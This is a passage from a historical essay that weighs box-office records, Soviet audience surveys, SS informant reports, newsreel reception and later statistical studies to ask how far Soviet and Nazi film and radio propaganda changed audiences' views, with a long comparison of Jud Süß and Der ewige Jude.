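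Soviet audiences did not avoid politics. The villains of *Miss Mend* are Western capitalists plotting a biological attack on the Soviet Union, so the most popular film in the table was a chase story with a political message. *Potemkin* also did respectably. It ranks sixth of the 96 films on Fedorov's list and *October* ranks tenth, both ahead of several well-known comedies, although the list lacks figures for some of the decade's biggest hits, such as the science-fiction film *Aelita*.

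*October* was still a financial disaster. It cost 656,000 rubles, and Sovkino calculated that rentals covered 19 percent of that. The Hollywood swashbuckler *Scaramouche* cost Sovkino about 22,000 rubles and earned more than six times that amount. Fedorov's ratio would give *Scaramouche* about 2.1 million Soviet viewers, the same as *Potemkin*.

These numbers also depend on who could get to a cinema. *The Development of Educational Cinema for Schools in the Soviet Union* (Serov, 2023) describes the filmgoers of the 1920s as predominantly urban and middle-class. The same Party conference that produced the attendance figures accused Sovkino of serving the urban bourgeoisie and neglecting the countryside. The Soviet Union had about 147 million people in 1926, so even if nobody saw *Potemkin* twice, fewer than one in sixty saw it in its first year. Most of the others had not rejected the film,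 and many lived in villages where no one had offered it to them.

After the conference the authorities cut film imports and demanded films that millions could follow. The best-known success of the next decade was *Chapaev* (1934), about a Red Army commander in the Civil War. It was openly political and became a huge hit, with a likeable hero, jokes and battle scenes. Its success shows that Soviet audiences would go to see propaganda. It is harder to say how much of that success came from the film itself, because *Chapaev* had sound, more cinemas to play in and far less foreign competition than *Potemkin*.

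### Why Germans filled the cinemas during the war

In Germany, films without an obvious message earned most of the box office, since only about one feature in six was overt propaganda. But some propaganda sold very well. Weckel lists several political films that filled cinemas for weeks, including *Wunschkonzert*, a wartime romance built around a radio request programme, and *Ohm Krüger*, an attack on the British set in the Boer War. Producers generally thought politics badly hurt ticket sales, but these films showed that enough Germans could tolerate it when it came with stars, an entertaining plot and expensive sets.

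Most of the propaganda hits came out during the war, when nearly every kind of film was gaining viewers. Attendance had risen each year since the Depression and peaked in 1943. The totals are estimates for a territory whose borders kept changing, but Weckel considers the trend unmistakable. Before the war, nearly a quarter of the population seems to have had too little interest in films to go at all. During the war, older people and others who had seldom gone before began going regularly.

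Historians disagree about what drew Germans to the cinema. Gerhard Stahr credits the newsreels, because Germans wanted to see how the war was going and, before television, could see it only at the cinema. His evidence is that ticket sales rose at cinemas on the outskirts of large cities, which showed the main feature later than cinemas in the centre did, and often for longer. This suggests that many people accepted an older feature to see the current newsreel. Stahr concludes that film did not mobilise Germans for war but that "the war mobilized the population for the cinema."

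Joseph Garncarz attributes the rise in ticket sales to the feature films. The state gave the big production companies, which it now owned, larger budgets and made them compete, and he argues that this produced more films people badly wanted to see. Weckel finds it strange that he ignores both the newsreels and Stahr's argument. She also points out that Germans had money and less and less to spend it on. As other goods and amusements disappeared, the cinema would have gained customers even if its programmes had stayed the same.

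Stahr's evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. People who had rarely gone to the cinema before may have preferred one near home, whatever was showing. His theory also fits the early war better than the peak in attendance. Audiences were enthusiastic about the newsreel during the invasion of France in 1940, but in March 1943 informers reported people arriving late or leaving early to avoid it, so newsreels can hardly explain that year's record attendance. Stahr allows for this by arguing that people who had first come for news kept coming for distraction, which brings his account close to Garncarz's.

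The dispute bears on the claim that audiences paid for emotion rather than information. If Stahr is even partly right, many Germans bought tickets to a melodrama because they wanted information about the war. Ticket totals can't settle the dispute because each ticket covered the whole programme.

### *Jud Süß* and *Der ewige Jude*

Two antisemitic films of 1940, the melodrama *Jud Süß* and the pseudo-documentary *Der ewige Jude*, seem to come closest to a test. The same ministry sponsored both, released them about two months apart and used them to attack the same minority.

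*Jud Süß* cost about 2.1 million Reichsmarks, which was high for a German feature, and brought in between 6.2 and 6.5 million. The studio's auditor put its audience in commercial cinemas at 21 million, and other estimates are close to 20 million. That works out to about 30 pfennigs per viewer, which, as with the Soviet figures, is probably the distributor's share and not the ticket price. The film ranked sixth among the thirty most popular German films of the war years.

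Comparable figures for the cost and receipts of *Der ewige Jude* are lacking, but Benz (2010), in *Der ewige Jude*, describes its launch. After a gala premiere in Berlin on 28 November 1940, the film was showing in 66 cinemas from the next day, with another 30 prints on the way. A newspaper critic expected it to dominate Berlin's screens for weeks. But the public came hesitantly or reluctantly, and Benz concludes that the film was not a box-office success. German History in Documents and Images ranks it far below both *Jud Süß* and *Die Rothschilds*, another antisemitic feature of that year.

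The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, however, calls the film quite popular with audiences in Germany and occupied Europe. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since Weckel writes that millions saw *Der ewige Jude*, a large audience for a documentary even if it is small compared with 20 million. She says much the same of *Triumph des Willens*, Leni Riefenstahl's film of the 1934 Nazi Party rally, so *Der ewige Jude* was not the only documentary to draw a smaller audience than successful features.

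It is tempting to read the result as a victory for emotion over information, but the two films differed in too many other ways.

The most obvious difference between the two films is the cast. *Jud Süß* starred the well-known actors Ferdinand Marian, Heinrich George, Werner Krauss and Kristina Söderbaum and had lavish sets and crowd scenes, while *Der ewige Jude* was narrated by a newsreel announcer. A harmless romance with the same stars might have sold just as many tickets. A melodramatic plot did not guarantee success by itself either, since most of the regime's other major antisemitic films were far less successful than *Jud Süß*.

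The authorities also kept part of the public away from *Der ewige Jude*. When leading Nazis saw it in September 1940, some objected strongly to showing its scenes of animal slaughter outside Party meetings, according to Hornshøj-Møller (1997), in *The Role of "Produced Reality" in the Decision-Making Process*. Goebbels had a milder version made for women and children and insisted on showing both versions in ordinary cinemas. Körling (2025), in *DER EWIGE JUDE (1940)*, notes that only adult men could see the uncut version. At the premiere, women could attend the four o'clock showing but not the one at half past six. A couple could see *Jud Süß* together, but not the uncut *Der ewige Jude*. Teenagers, who were among the keenest filmgoers, could not see the uncut version either.

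Marketing probably widened the gap. The controlled press fully supported both films, so *Der ewige Jude* did not fail for lack of publicity. But its advertising emphasized the slaughter scenes, and cinema notices stated whether a showing included them. This may have attracted some men and must have put off many other people. Advertising can make people aware of a film, as Weckel observes, but it can't make the film a hit unless viewers recommend it.

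Organised screenings distort the count in both directions. The SS and the police had to watch both *Jud Süß* and *Der ewige Jude*, so part of each film's audience had no choice. German History in Documents and Images' *The Eternal Jew (1940)* adds that Party organisations such as the Hitler Youth regularly showed *Der ewige Jude* at their meetings. Members who had seen it there had little reason to buy a ticket, so its ticket sales understate how many people it reached.

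*Der ewige Jude* also came out last. *Die Rothschilds* opened in July 1940, *Jud Süß* reached German cinemas on 24 September, and *Der ewige Jude* followed at the end of November, when some filmgoers may have had enough of the subject. Hornshøj-Møller argues that Hitler had approved *Der ewige Jude* by May and that the regime held it back until *Jud Süß* was ready, so that the melodrama would arouse feelings the documentary could then "prove" correct. If this is right, the regime meant the two films to work together rather than compete.

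Even without these problems, the comparison could not show whether accuracy mattered, because both films were false. *Jud Süß*, a drama, sold far more tickets than the film presented as a documentary, which suggests that looking factual did little in itself to attract viewers. The sales figures don't show how an honest documentary would have done, or whether viewers would have avoided *Jud Süß* if they had known that its central crime was invented.

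### What a ticket can prove

Opening-night sales mostly reflect what people expect to enjoy, and a long run suggests that they did enjoy it and told their friends. On that evidence, Soviet and German audiences preferred strong stories, and German audiences also preferred familiar stars. They accepted propaganda that offered these things. But ticket sales don't distinguish a Berliner who went to *Jud Süß* to see Söderbaum from one who went because he already hated Jews, and they don't show whether the film changed anyone's opinion.

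Sales do limit how much a film could have done directly, since it can't persuade people who never see it. Its total effect depends on how many people it reaches and how far it moves them on average:

*people whose view changes, on balance = viewers × average effect per viewer*

Suppose a melodrama reaches 20 million people and changes the minds of 1 in 100, while a documentary reaches 2 million and changes the minds of 5 in 100. These rates are invented, but they show how the melodrama could change 200,000 minds and the documentary only 100,000, even though the documentary is five times as persuasive per viewer. Box-office records help estimate how many people saw a film, but they don't measure its average effect on viewers, which could have been large, zero or even negative for a film that sold 20 million tickets.

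## What surveys and informers recorded about audiences

Both regimes tried to find out what audiences thought of films. Soviet researchers in the 1920s asked viewers openly, on printed forms. In wartime Germany, the SS sent agents into cinemas to listen to audiences. The records cover what audiences liked, what they understood and sometimes what they believed, but almost nobody checked whether a film had changed a viewer's mind.

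### The anketa

In 1927 the Soviet critic Mikhail Levidov imagined a film industry that would test each new film on its first audiences and use the results to make the next one. Researchers were already studying viewers by then. *Probing the Heart and Mind of the Viewer* (Toropova, 2017) describes research groups in state agencies, theatres and film organisations, which usually used a printed audience questionnaire called the *anketa*. The Theatre Research Workshop, part of the state committee for political education, handed out tens of thousands of questionnaires in cinemas, theatres and circuses in four cities. An association of film makers tried out 2,000 copies and hoped to distribute half a million. In one version, viewers tore out the answer they wanted, so they didn't need a pencil.

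The forms asked about age, occupation and Party membership, and about favourite films and actors. If the researchers wanted a verdict on one film, they usually offered two or three set answers, such as approval, dislike or neutrality. They then worked out a success coefficient:

*success coefficient = (positive answers − negative answers) ÷ questionnaires returned*

If 1,000 people return the form, of whom 620 liked the film, 230 disliked it and 150 were neutral, the coefficient is (620 − 230) ÷ 1,000, or 0.39, on a scale from −1 to +1. It would also be 0.39 if 390 people liked the film, 610 were neutral and nobody disliked it. The coefficient therefore doesn't show whether a film divided its audience or left most of it indifferent, which a propagandist would want to know.

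The coefficient also leaves out everyone who did not return the form. If the researchers in this example had handed out 2,000 forms, and the 1,000 people who never replied had all disliked the film, the score for the whole audience would have been about −0.31.

Workers told the researchers that they preferred Soviet films, while traders preferred foreign ones. Young people liked adventures and stunts, and older people liked drama. The workers' answers about Soviet films are hard to trust, because they knew what they were supposed to like. Zhdankova (2022), in *Кинотеатр для «нового человека»* ("Cinema Theatres for the 'New Man'"), quotes a young worker who went to an expensive cinema in the city centre. When a questionnaire asked if he liked the other people there, he objected that a worker obviously doesn't like an audience of NEPmen, the private traders who had prospered under the New Economic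 Policy.

Zhdankova considers the questionnaires one of the richest sources on Soviet filmgoers, although the samples were narrow. The answers are probably most reliable where there was no politically correct response, or where people gave the wrong one. In 1928, surveyors asked workers why they went to commercial cinemas when their own clubs showed films more cheaply. The workers said the cinemas had better music, more room and fewer hooligans. One man from a large textile mill complained, as did his workmates, that newsreels reached their club a year late, and he asked why the hell anyone should watch them by then. At least some of this audience wanted to learn something new from newsreels.

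Surveys about individual films could record strong reactions without explaining them. The title of Vincent Bohlinger's 2011 analysis of survey responses to Eisenstein's *October*, "Engrossing! Exciting! Incomprehensible? Boring!", suggests how far opinions differed. *October and the Question of Cinematic Thinking* calls the film's climax, the storming of the Winter Palace, largely fiction because the actual takeover was mostly bloodless. Viewers who found the scene exciting may have taken it for history, or they may have known it was largely invented and enjoyed it anyway. Asking whether they liked the film would not separate the two groups.

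### From viewers' tastes to correct responses

Some researchers preferred watching viewers to questioning them. Observers recorded an audience's reactions on a scale from loud applause to walking out, and matched them to moments in the performance. They divided one play into 415 segments. Others photographed the faces of peasants and children during screenings. At a Moscow institute, Abram Gelmont sat children in a special chair with instruments on the chest and left arm to measure breathing and pulse. A tapping device under the right hand showed when the film disturbed the child's control of movement. In 1928 Eisenstein planned to film a spectator's face in close-up and project it beside the film the spectator had been watching.

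These methods kept people from giving the answer they thought the researcher wanted, but they were much worse at showing what a reaction meant. A communist's heart and a priest's might both have raced during *Potemkin*. In the early 1930s the psychologist L. M. Skorodumov complained that heart rate and blood pressure were useless for finding out whether a viewer had drawn the right ideological conclusions. He also disliked the anketa, which he said treated people as mechanical sorting machines.

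During the forced industrialisation that began in the late 1920s, the authorities became less concerned with what audiences wanted and more concerned with whether they understood the message. Toropova argues that Stalin's cultural policies ended only the study of tastes, and that psychologists went on looking for ways to manage viewers' responses until the end of 1936. Historians have often assumed that these policies ended audience research altogether. Some organisations began to combine research with instruction. One film society collected viewers' comments for a display board and also ran a competition with prizes for "correct" answers.

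The state film school's psychologists worked more carefully. They had small groups speak their thoughts aloud during a film and then interviewed each person. One of them, Petr Rudik, studied *The Great Consoler* (1933), about an imprisoned writer who decides to bear witness to injustice instead of comforting his readers. Its director, Kuleshov, had spent his career showing how editing controls what viewers infer, but Rudik found that 78 percent of the viewers misinterpreted the film. Thirty-nine percent thought that a story the writer had made up was part of the film's real events, and many were more interested in that story's heroic safecracker than in the writer.

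Rudik's colleague Olga Nikiforova came close to running an experiment when she altered a film and looked for a change in viewers' responses. In *Counterplan* (1932), an ageing factory worker struggles with drink and eventually redeems himself. Many viewers at first took him for a saboteur because the film introduces him gulping vodka at breakfast. Nikiforova removed the first 25 shots and showed the new version to a selected group, none of whom made that mistake. However, this group may not have been comparable to the earlier viewers.

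Nikiforova also concluded that films that demand a lot of intellectual effort leave viewers with little energy for emotional involvement. This gives some support to filmmakers who preferred simple, emotional stories, but it concerns how easy a film is to follow, not whether it is accurate. Rudik saw no reason for a film to work differently from a Party resolution in *Pravda*, which he said conveyed the same thing to every reader. Even if he was right about resolutions, people can fully understand a resolution or a film and still disagree with it. Toropova describes no study that compared viewers' political opinions before and after a film. The film school closed its research section in February 1937, after a Party decree against the psychological testing of children had led to a wider clampdown on psychology.

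### How the SD listened

The SD used informants rather than questionnaires to learn how German audiences reacted to films. According to Tegel, it began sending agents to cinemas in May 1940. Local offices wrote up what their informants had seen and heard, and the Berlin office edited the material and circulated it to the leadership.

The reports included news that was unwelcome to the leadership. In German History in Documents and Images' translated *SD Report to the Party Chancellery on Basic Questions* (November 1943), the SD warned that people lost trust in the leadership when the burdens of war fell unequally and some had "back doors". Informants also reported that cinema audiences, who had some cover in the dark, laughed at Hermann Göring's showy uniforms and booed the actress Lída Baarová, who was Goebbels's mistress.

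The reports are still poor measures of opinion. An informant would notice one person shouting but could say little about three hundred who sat quietly. Frightened people kept their views to themselves, and informants reported what they thought mattered. Officials in Berlin then rewrote the results, for example by changing "comments" to "demonstrations" in a report on *Jud Süß*. Paul Lesch, who found the original, traced it to Luxembourg, which Germany had occupied in 1940. A book published in 2000 changed the demonstrations to "riots".

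Something similar had happened in 1935, when a Berlin cinema showed a Swedish comedy advertised as antisemitic. The Nazi Party newspaper first reported catcalls mixed with applause. The next day's front page turned this into an incident of "Jewish impudence". Two months later, in a speech at Nuremberg, Hitler complained about Jewish protests.

It therefore makes sense to trust unwelcome reports more. An informant took no risk by describing enthusiasm for an antisemitic film that the propaganda ministry had ordered, but it was more awkward to report boredom with a newsreel that Goebbels helped to edit. This is only a rule of thumb, since the SS may have been glad to embarrass a rival's ministry.

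### Reactions to *Jud Süß* and *Der ewige Jude*

By this standard the evidence on *Jud Süß* is thin. The Luxembourg report is evidence that some people in the audience made hostile remarks about Jews. The film may have made them hostile, or it may have given them an occasion to voice what they already thought.

Luxembourgers generally resented German rule. One SD agent wrote in despair that anyone who thought they could be won over must be living on the moon or suffering from severe dementia. Luxembourgers disliked German newsreels but enjoyed German features, including *Die goldene Stadt* (1942), an anti-Czech melodrama by Veit Harlan, the director of *Jud Süß*. Four years earlier, Luxembourg audiences had openly objected to newsreel coverage of Germany's carving up of Czechoslovakia. Tegel, following Lesch, thinks they failed to detect the melodrama's propaganda, but they may have noticed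 it and not cared. Either way, an audience wary of German news enjoyed an anti-Czech film, though nobody recorded whether it made them think worse of Czechs.

Thomas Cripps's encyclopedia entry on *Der ewige Jude* summarises official reports that the film attracted only "the politically active" in a few cities, and that audiences felt relieved when Hitler appeared at the end. The finding about who attended fits the film's weak ticket sales, and officials had little reason to invent it. But if most of the audience were committed Nazis, their relief at seeing Hitler is weak evidence of how anyone else felt. His speech also comes soon after the long scenes of animal slaughter, and some viewers may simply have been glad that those were over.

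Published reviews don't show what audiences thought, because the regime controlled the press. An anonymous critic in the Party's monthly for propagandists praised *The Eternal Jew* for its "genuine material taken from real life", which is what the ministry wanted people to believe the film contained (German Propaganda Archive, *A Nazi review of "The Eternal Jew"*, 1940).

SS men and policemen had to watch both films. In *Jud Süß*, Niven traces the order to watch Harlan's film to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Eternal Jew Film Poster*, concentration camp guards also had to watch *Der ewige Jude*. Some of these viewers went on to take part in mass murder, so even a small effect on them could have had terrible consequences.

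After the war, many perpetrators testified that they had believed the propaganda. *Using Authentic Nazi Propaganda in Teaching the Holocaust* (Hornshøj-Møller, 1997) quotes the 1961 court statement of Kurt Möbius, a former policeman who served at the Chełmno extermination camp. Möbius said he had believed the propaganda that all Jews were criminals and subhuman, and that disobeying orders had therefore never entered his mind. Hornshøj-Møller treats this as proof that the strategy behind *Der ewige Jude* worked. But Möbius doesn't mention a film in the passage, and a man explaining his part in mass murder had a strong motive to blame propaganda, as Speer had at Nuremberg. Even if he was telling the truth, his statement doesn't show how much of his belief came from films rather than from years of speeches, newspapers and police training.

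Between 1973 and 1975, Hornshøj-Møller's group showed *Der ewige Jude* to 1,200 Danish students aged 16 to 19 and gave them an anonymous questionnaire with 25 questions, some designed to catch dishonest answers. Only one student reported thinking worse of Jews afterwards, and his other answers suggested that he had already been antisemitic. About 60 percent considered the film's subject still relevant, but half of these were thinking of something other than Jews, such as Danish attitudes to Turkish and Yugoslav workers.

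The survey had no control group and relied on students to notice and admit a change in themselves. The students also knew about the Holocaust, and no government was telling them that the film was true. So we can't infer from the result how Germans reacted in 1940. But it is evidence against the idea that the film's images are enough to persuade anyone who sees them.

### The newsreel as a test of accuracy

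The newsreel offers a better test of whether accuracy mattered, because most filmgoers had no way to check the story of an eighteenth-century financier. Germans saw a new newsreel every week throughout the war, and they could compare it with letters from the front, the stories of soldiers on leave and, later, the bombed streets outside. Its claims also became less true as the war went on.

The newsreel relied heavily on emotion. The film critic Siegfried Kracauer, writing in exile in New York, calculated that spoken commentary took up less than a third of the German newsreels of the early war years, compared with 80 to 90 percent of the shots in American ones. The German newsreels conveyed most of their message through pictures, music and the noise of battle. The cameramen belonged to the armed forces and filmed in combat, so audiences could see the fighting from the cockpit of a plane. In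 May 1940 the ministry lengthened the newsreel to 40 minutes. During the invasion of France that spring, the press and the SD's informants reported enthusiastic audiences.

Weckel describes how the newsreel filled up with training exercises and everyday military life after the German advance in Russia stopped in the winter of 1941, and how audiences grew bored and more critical. Some people, including soldiers on leave, loudly objected in the cinema to scenes they thought were staged or inaccurate. Even more viewers were annoyed that the newsreel kept announcing victories. Goebbels seems to have seen the danger and wanted to prepare the public for hardship, but he apparently could not persuade Hitler, who insisted that the newsreel show victories even when there weren't any. In January 1942 Goebbels noted in his diary that audiences were applauding the newsreel less.

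By the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, people were avoiding the newsreel by arriving late. Goebbels ordered cinemas to refuse entry once the newsreel had started. In the summer of 1944, when nobody could deny the defeats any longer, the newsreel turned to fear of what the enemy would do to Germans. That didn't win audiences back either, and informants still described people coming late or leaving early.

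The newsreel's lies got worse at the same time as the war news, so it is hard to tell whether the lies drove audiences away. People may have stopped watching because they no longer believed the newsreel, because defeat was depressing, or because footage of training exercises is dull. Tegel thinks the newsreel's success depended on the course of the war, and that skilled film making could not make up for losing it.

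The evidence from France partly supports Tegel. French audiences whistled, coughed and even used sneezing powder during German-controlled newsreels, and cinemas in the occupied zone had to leave the lights partly on. The protests died down in 1941, when the newsreels had improved and many people had become convinced that Germany could not lose. They grew again from late 1942, although the newsreels were well shot and skilfully edited. By 1943 the newsreels had lost all credibility. Audiences seem to have tolerated them only while they thought Germany was winning.

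Even so, accuracy can't be dismissed as a cause. If German audiences had only wanted to escape bad news, they would have welcomed reports of victories, but the false victories annoyed them more than the staged scenes did. Their complaints were also specific, and some came from soldiers who knew what the front looked like. Hitler had described the same reaction to the comic papers of the First World War, saying that readers felt cheated once they met the real enemy.

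### Turning to foreign radio

Many Germans also looked for another source of news, which is hard to explain by war-weariness alone. The regime made listening to foreign stations a crime when the war began. Franz Gürtner, the justice minister, had warned that a ban would make people doubt the accuracy of German news, and Weckel thinks it apparently did. In July 1943 the SD reported that listening was increasing. People rarely admitted to it, but many argued that the British were allowed to listen to foreign stations, and that German radio carried so little news that it drove Germans to enemy stations.

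Both the SD and the exiled Social Democrats, who collected their own secret reports from Germany, found that listening to foreign radio was widespread, even among supporters of the regime. The two organisations had opposite reasons to exaggerate, so their agreement makes the finding more credible. American occupation forces also polled Germans anonymously at the end of the war, and about 51 percent said they had listened, most often to Radio Luxembourg, followed by the BBC's German service.

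In three towns in Hesse, pollsters asked the listeners when they had started:

| When they began listening | Share of listeners |
|---|---|
| Before the war | 43% |
| After Stalingrad | 23% |
| After the Normandy landings | 19% |
| In 1945 | 15% |

The largest group had started while listening was still legal, so disappointment with wartime news can't explain why they began. The other 57 percent said they started at Stalingrad or later, which fits the newsreel's loss of credibility. The figures are rough, though, and include no one who started between 1939 and the end of 1942. That seems unlikely and may reflect how the pollsters grouped the answers.

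The reasons people gave for listening bear more directly on accuracy. Forty-one percent thought foreign news was truthful, 24 percent said it helped them understand events better, and 22 percent wanted to compare it with German reports and make up their own minds. Many had broken the law to hear this news, which was mostly bad for their own country. They were answering an army that had just defeated them, but the questionnaires were anonymous, so they gained nothing by pleasing it.

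But they didn't believe every enemy station. Respondents often called Radio Moscow unpopular, which suggests that they also judged a source by what they already thought of the people behind it.

### Kershaw's argument and Weckel's reply

Kershaw argued that propaganda worked best where it matched existing opinion. He started with the regime's general aims, which he thought were to prepare Germans for war and then keep up their morale. Within these aims he identified four themes: the national community, racial purity, hatred of enemies and trust in the leadership. He then compared each theme with what people had thought about it beforehand.

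| What people already thought | What the propaganda promoted | Kershaw's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| They widely shared the values | Hatred of the "Marxist" left; trust in Hitler | Successful |
| They had prejudices and little knowledge | Racial purity and antisemitism | Much less effective than historians had often assumed |
| Their views were mixed | A united national community | Limited |
| They firmly disagreed or disbelieved | Readiness for war and, from 1942, belief in victory | Almost total failure |

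Kershaw argued that antisemitic propaganda met little resistance because few Germans had regular contact with Jews and nothing in their education opposed prejudice against them. He thought Germans usually responded to the persecution of Jews with indifference rather than enthusiasm. But a regime that wants to deport a minority may need only indifference from most of the population.

Kershaw's scheme fits much of the evidence from cinemas. Tegel applies it to France, where newsreels had trouble presenting Britain as an enemy but more success with anti-Bolshevism. It also fits the German newsreel after 1942. It is less helpful for 1940, when audiences were enthusiastic about the newsreel from France even though most Germans had recently been afraid of war. The difference was that Germany was now winning quickly. Audiences may still have wished the war had never started, even as they cheered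 the victories.

Weckel objects that Kershaw did not study what people read, heard and watched. A historian working this way can't tell whether Germans who trusted Hitler in 1938 did so because of films, the radio or having a job again. The later view that propaganda depended on military success and material benefits has the same weakness.

Weckel instead proposes studying how particular people used particular media. In November 1933, for example, Hitler gave a radio speech to workers at a Berlin factory. A nineteen-year-old gardener's apprentice, who had once sympathised with the left, wrote in her diary that he spoke plainly and understood workers' troubles, and that she had found herself shouting "Heil Hitler" along with the crowd. Victor Klemperer, a professor whom the regime later forced out of his post for being Jewish, heard the same broadcast and described a hoarse, screaming voice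 with the whine of a sectarian preacher. Weckel concludes that such reactions reveal more about the listeners than about the speech.

The diaries record individual reactions in more detail than any SD report, but even two hundred diaries couldn't show how many Germans felt like the apprentice, or what she would have thought of Hitler if her employer had not owned a radio. Testing Kershaw's claim about prior prejudice requires comparing places where people were more and less antisemitic before the propaganda reached them, which economists have since done with statistics.

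## What statistical studies of exposure to propaganda show

In 1996 and 2006, a large German social survey asked people what they thought of Jews. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used the answers to look for lasting effects of Nazi propaganda half a century after it had stopped. They also knew how many cinema seats each town had, so their study is directly relevant to film propaganda.

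### Cinema seats and the children of the 1930s

The sample covered about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents. Three of the survey's questions were only about Jews: whether they have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly to blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. Voigtländer and Voth counted people as committed antisemites if they scored 6 or 7 out of 7 on all three. About 4 percent of the whole sample met this standard, compared with about 10 percent of people born in the 1930s. The share among people born in other decades was 3.6 percent, and it was 5.8 percentage points higher among those born in the 1930s after adjustment for education, town size and other differences.

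People born in the 1930s were between 6 and 15 when the war ended. Those born in the 1920s also grew up under the Nazis, and their average opinion of Jews was unusually bad too, but the men among them were no more likely than others to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. Two findings give this some support, though it sounds like an explanation found after the fact. Women born in the 1920s were more likely than others to be committed antisemites, and fewer men of that age survived to take part in the survey in places with a record of antisemitic activity.

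To test whether earlier prejudice made a difference, Voigtländer and Voth collected each district's votes for openly antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. In the third of districts where those parties had done worst, a little over 2 percent of people were committed antisemites at the time of the surveys. In the third where they had done best, nearly 8 percent were. That gap could exist without any Nazi propaganda, because parents pass prejudices on to their children. The better test is whether people born in the 1930s stand out *more* in the districts with an antisemitic past, and they do. Voigtländer and Voth's estimates work out roughly as follows:

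*extra committed antisemites among people born in the 1930s (percentage points) = 4.3 + 0.4 × pre-1914 antisemitic vote (percent)*

In a town where the antisemitic parties had averaged 10 percent, the excess would be about 8.3 points. This is good evidence for Kershaw's view that propaganda works best on people who already half agree with it. But the excess is still 4.3 points in a town where those parties had won nothing, so Nazi indoctrination seems to have produced antisemites in less promising places too. (The parties often put up no candidate, and Voigtländer and Voth counted this as zero votes. Leaving those towns out gave very similar results.)

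The rise in antisemitism among people who grew up under the Nazis was not detectably larger in towns with more cinema seats per head, more radio subscribers or more Party members. The estimates were close to zero, with narrow margins of error.

This is the only result in the study that concerns film, and it is weaker than it looks, because the number of cinema seats is a poor measure of how many films people saw. One cinema might fill its seats every night and another only on Saturdays. Seat numbers also don't show which films were playing, and most were not overt propaganda. The Hitler Youth showed films at its own meetings, so its members could see them without going to a cinema. The oldest people in the group were also only ten when *Jud Süß* opened.

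The survey also recorded where people lived when they were interviewed, which was not always where they had grown up. Someone who spent the 1930s in Breslau and later moved to Hamburg would be counted as having lived near Hamburg's cinemas. Errors like this usually make a real effect look smaller. But they should also have weakened the link with pre-1914 votes, which still showed up, so these errors alone probably don't explain why cinema seats predicted nothing.

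Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organisations were probably responsible for the greater antisemitism among Germans who were children in the 1930s. They reach this conclusion mostly by ruling out other explanations, because every German town had Nazi schooling and they had no town without it for comparison. Those children also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation at an impressionable age, which could have affected their views. Germans born before 1920 could watch the same films as adults, yet they were less antisemitic in the surveys than people who had been children at the time. This counts against films being the main cause, although adults may have been harder to change.

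The study can't separate the effect of emotion from that of information, because it measures only the combined effect of twelve years of lessons, songs and films. It also can't show whether true claims would have had a different effect from false ones, because the regime gave no group of German children an accurate account of Jews.

### Radio before and after January 1933

Radio makes a better natural experiment than cinema because the same transmitters carried opposite messages within a few years. German stations mostly avoided politics before 1929. The government then added pro-government political news and kept Nazis and Communists off the air. Hitler gained control of the stations when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and they immediately began broadcasting Nazi propaganda.

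Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with good and bad reception as the content changed. They predicted the strength of the signal in each place from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. This avoids much of the trouble with comparing radio owners and non-owners. They also estimated how the Nazis would have done with no radio at all:

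| Election | What the radio carried | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Political news favouring the government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Five weeks of Nazi propaganda | 43.9% | 41.0% |

In August 1933 Goebbels claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. By these estimates, radio reduced the Nazi vote while their opponents ran it, then added about 3 percentage points to their vote share in March 1933, roughly a quarter of their gain since the previous November. The Nazis also arrested Communist leaders and broke up their opponents' meetings before the March election. The comparison between places with and without a radio signal accounts for this repression as long as it was equal in both.

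Later elections under Hitler don't show what voters wanted, so Adena and colleagues looked for other signs of support. They counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by other Germans. Radio exposure increased both on average. The effect was largest in places with a history of antisemitism, which they measured by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50, or by votes for extreme nationalists in 1924. In places with a sizeable Jewish community and no such history, radio reduced both.

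The backfire is also evidence of how the propaganda worked. A broadcast can change people's minds, or it can show people who already hate Jews that nobody will punish them for acting on that hatred. Economists call the second possibility coordination. Adena and colleagues argue that a signal of permission might have no effect in a tolerant town but should not reduce denunciations, so at least part of the effect must come from changed opinions. That seems right for the tolerant towns, but in the others permission could still account for a good deal of the increase.

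Adena and colleagues found that radio had an effect, while Voigtländer and Voth found that radio subscriptions predicted nothing. The results may differ because the two studies measured different things. Adena and colleagues used signal strength and counted what people, presumably mostly adults, did at the time. Voigtländer and Voth used subscriptions and the opinions, sixty years later, of people who had been children then. Radio could have led adults to write letters in 1936 without affecting their children's opinions in 1996. Both studies found that propaganda had more effect where prejudice was already strong.

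Adena and colleagues can show that it mattered who controlled the radio, but not whether the truth of the broadcasts mattered, since the government's news was slanted as well. Nor did they measure how emotional the programmes were. The 1930 result does at least suggest that political news and commentary could move voters, and not only stories of heroes and villains. (It would be wrong to conclude that the government's broadcasts worked better because 4.1 is more than 2.9. They had much longer to work.)

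### Hitler's speeches and the Hamburg marches

Until 1933 the Nazis relied heavily on meetings, with Hitler as the main attraction. Between March 1927 and March 1933 he made 455 public appearances to audiences totalling at least 4.5 million. If a gifted speaker could reliably win votes by appealing to people's feelings, one would expect to see that effect from these appearances.

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, compared counties within ten kilometres of a Hitler speech with similar counties further away. Hitler favoured populous places and, once he began flying to meetings in 1932, places near an airfield. To account for this, Selb and Munzert paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had looked about equally likely to get a visit, and compared how much the vote in each had changed since the last election. If the Nazi vote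 rose by 15 points in the visited county and 14 in the other, they would attribute 1 point to the speech.

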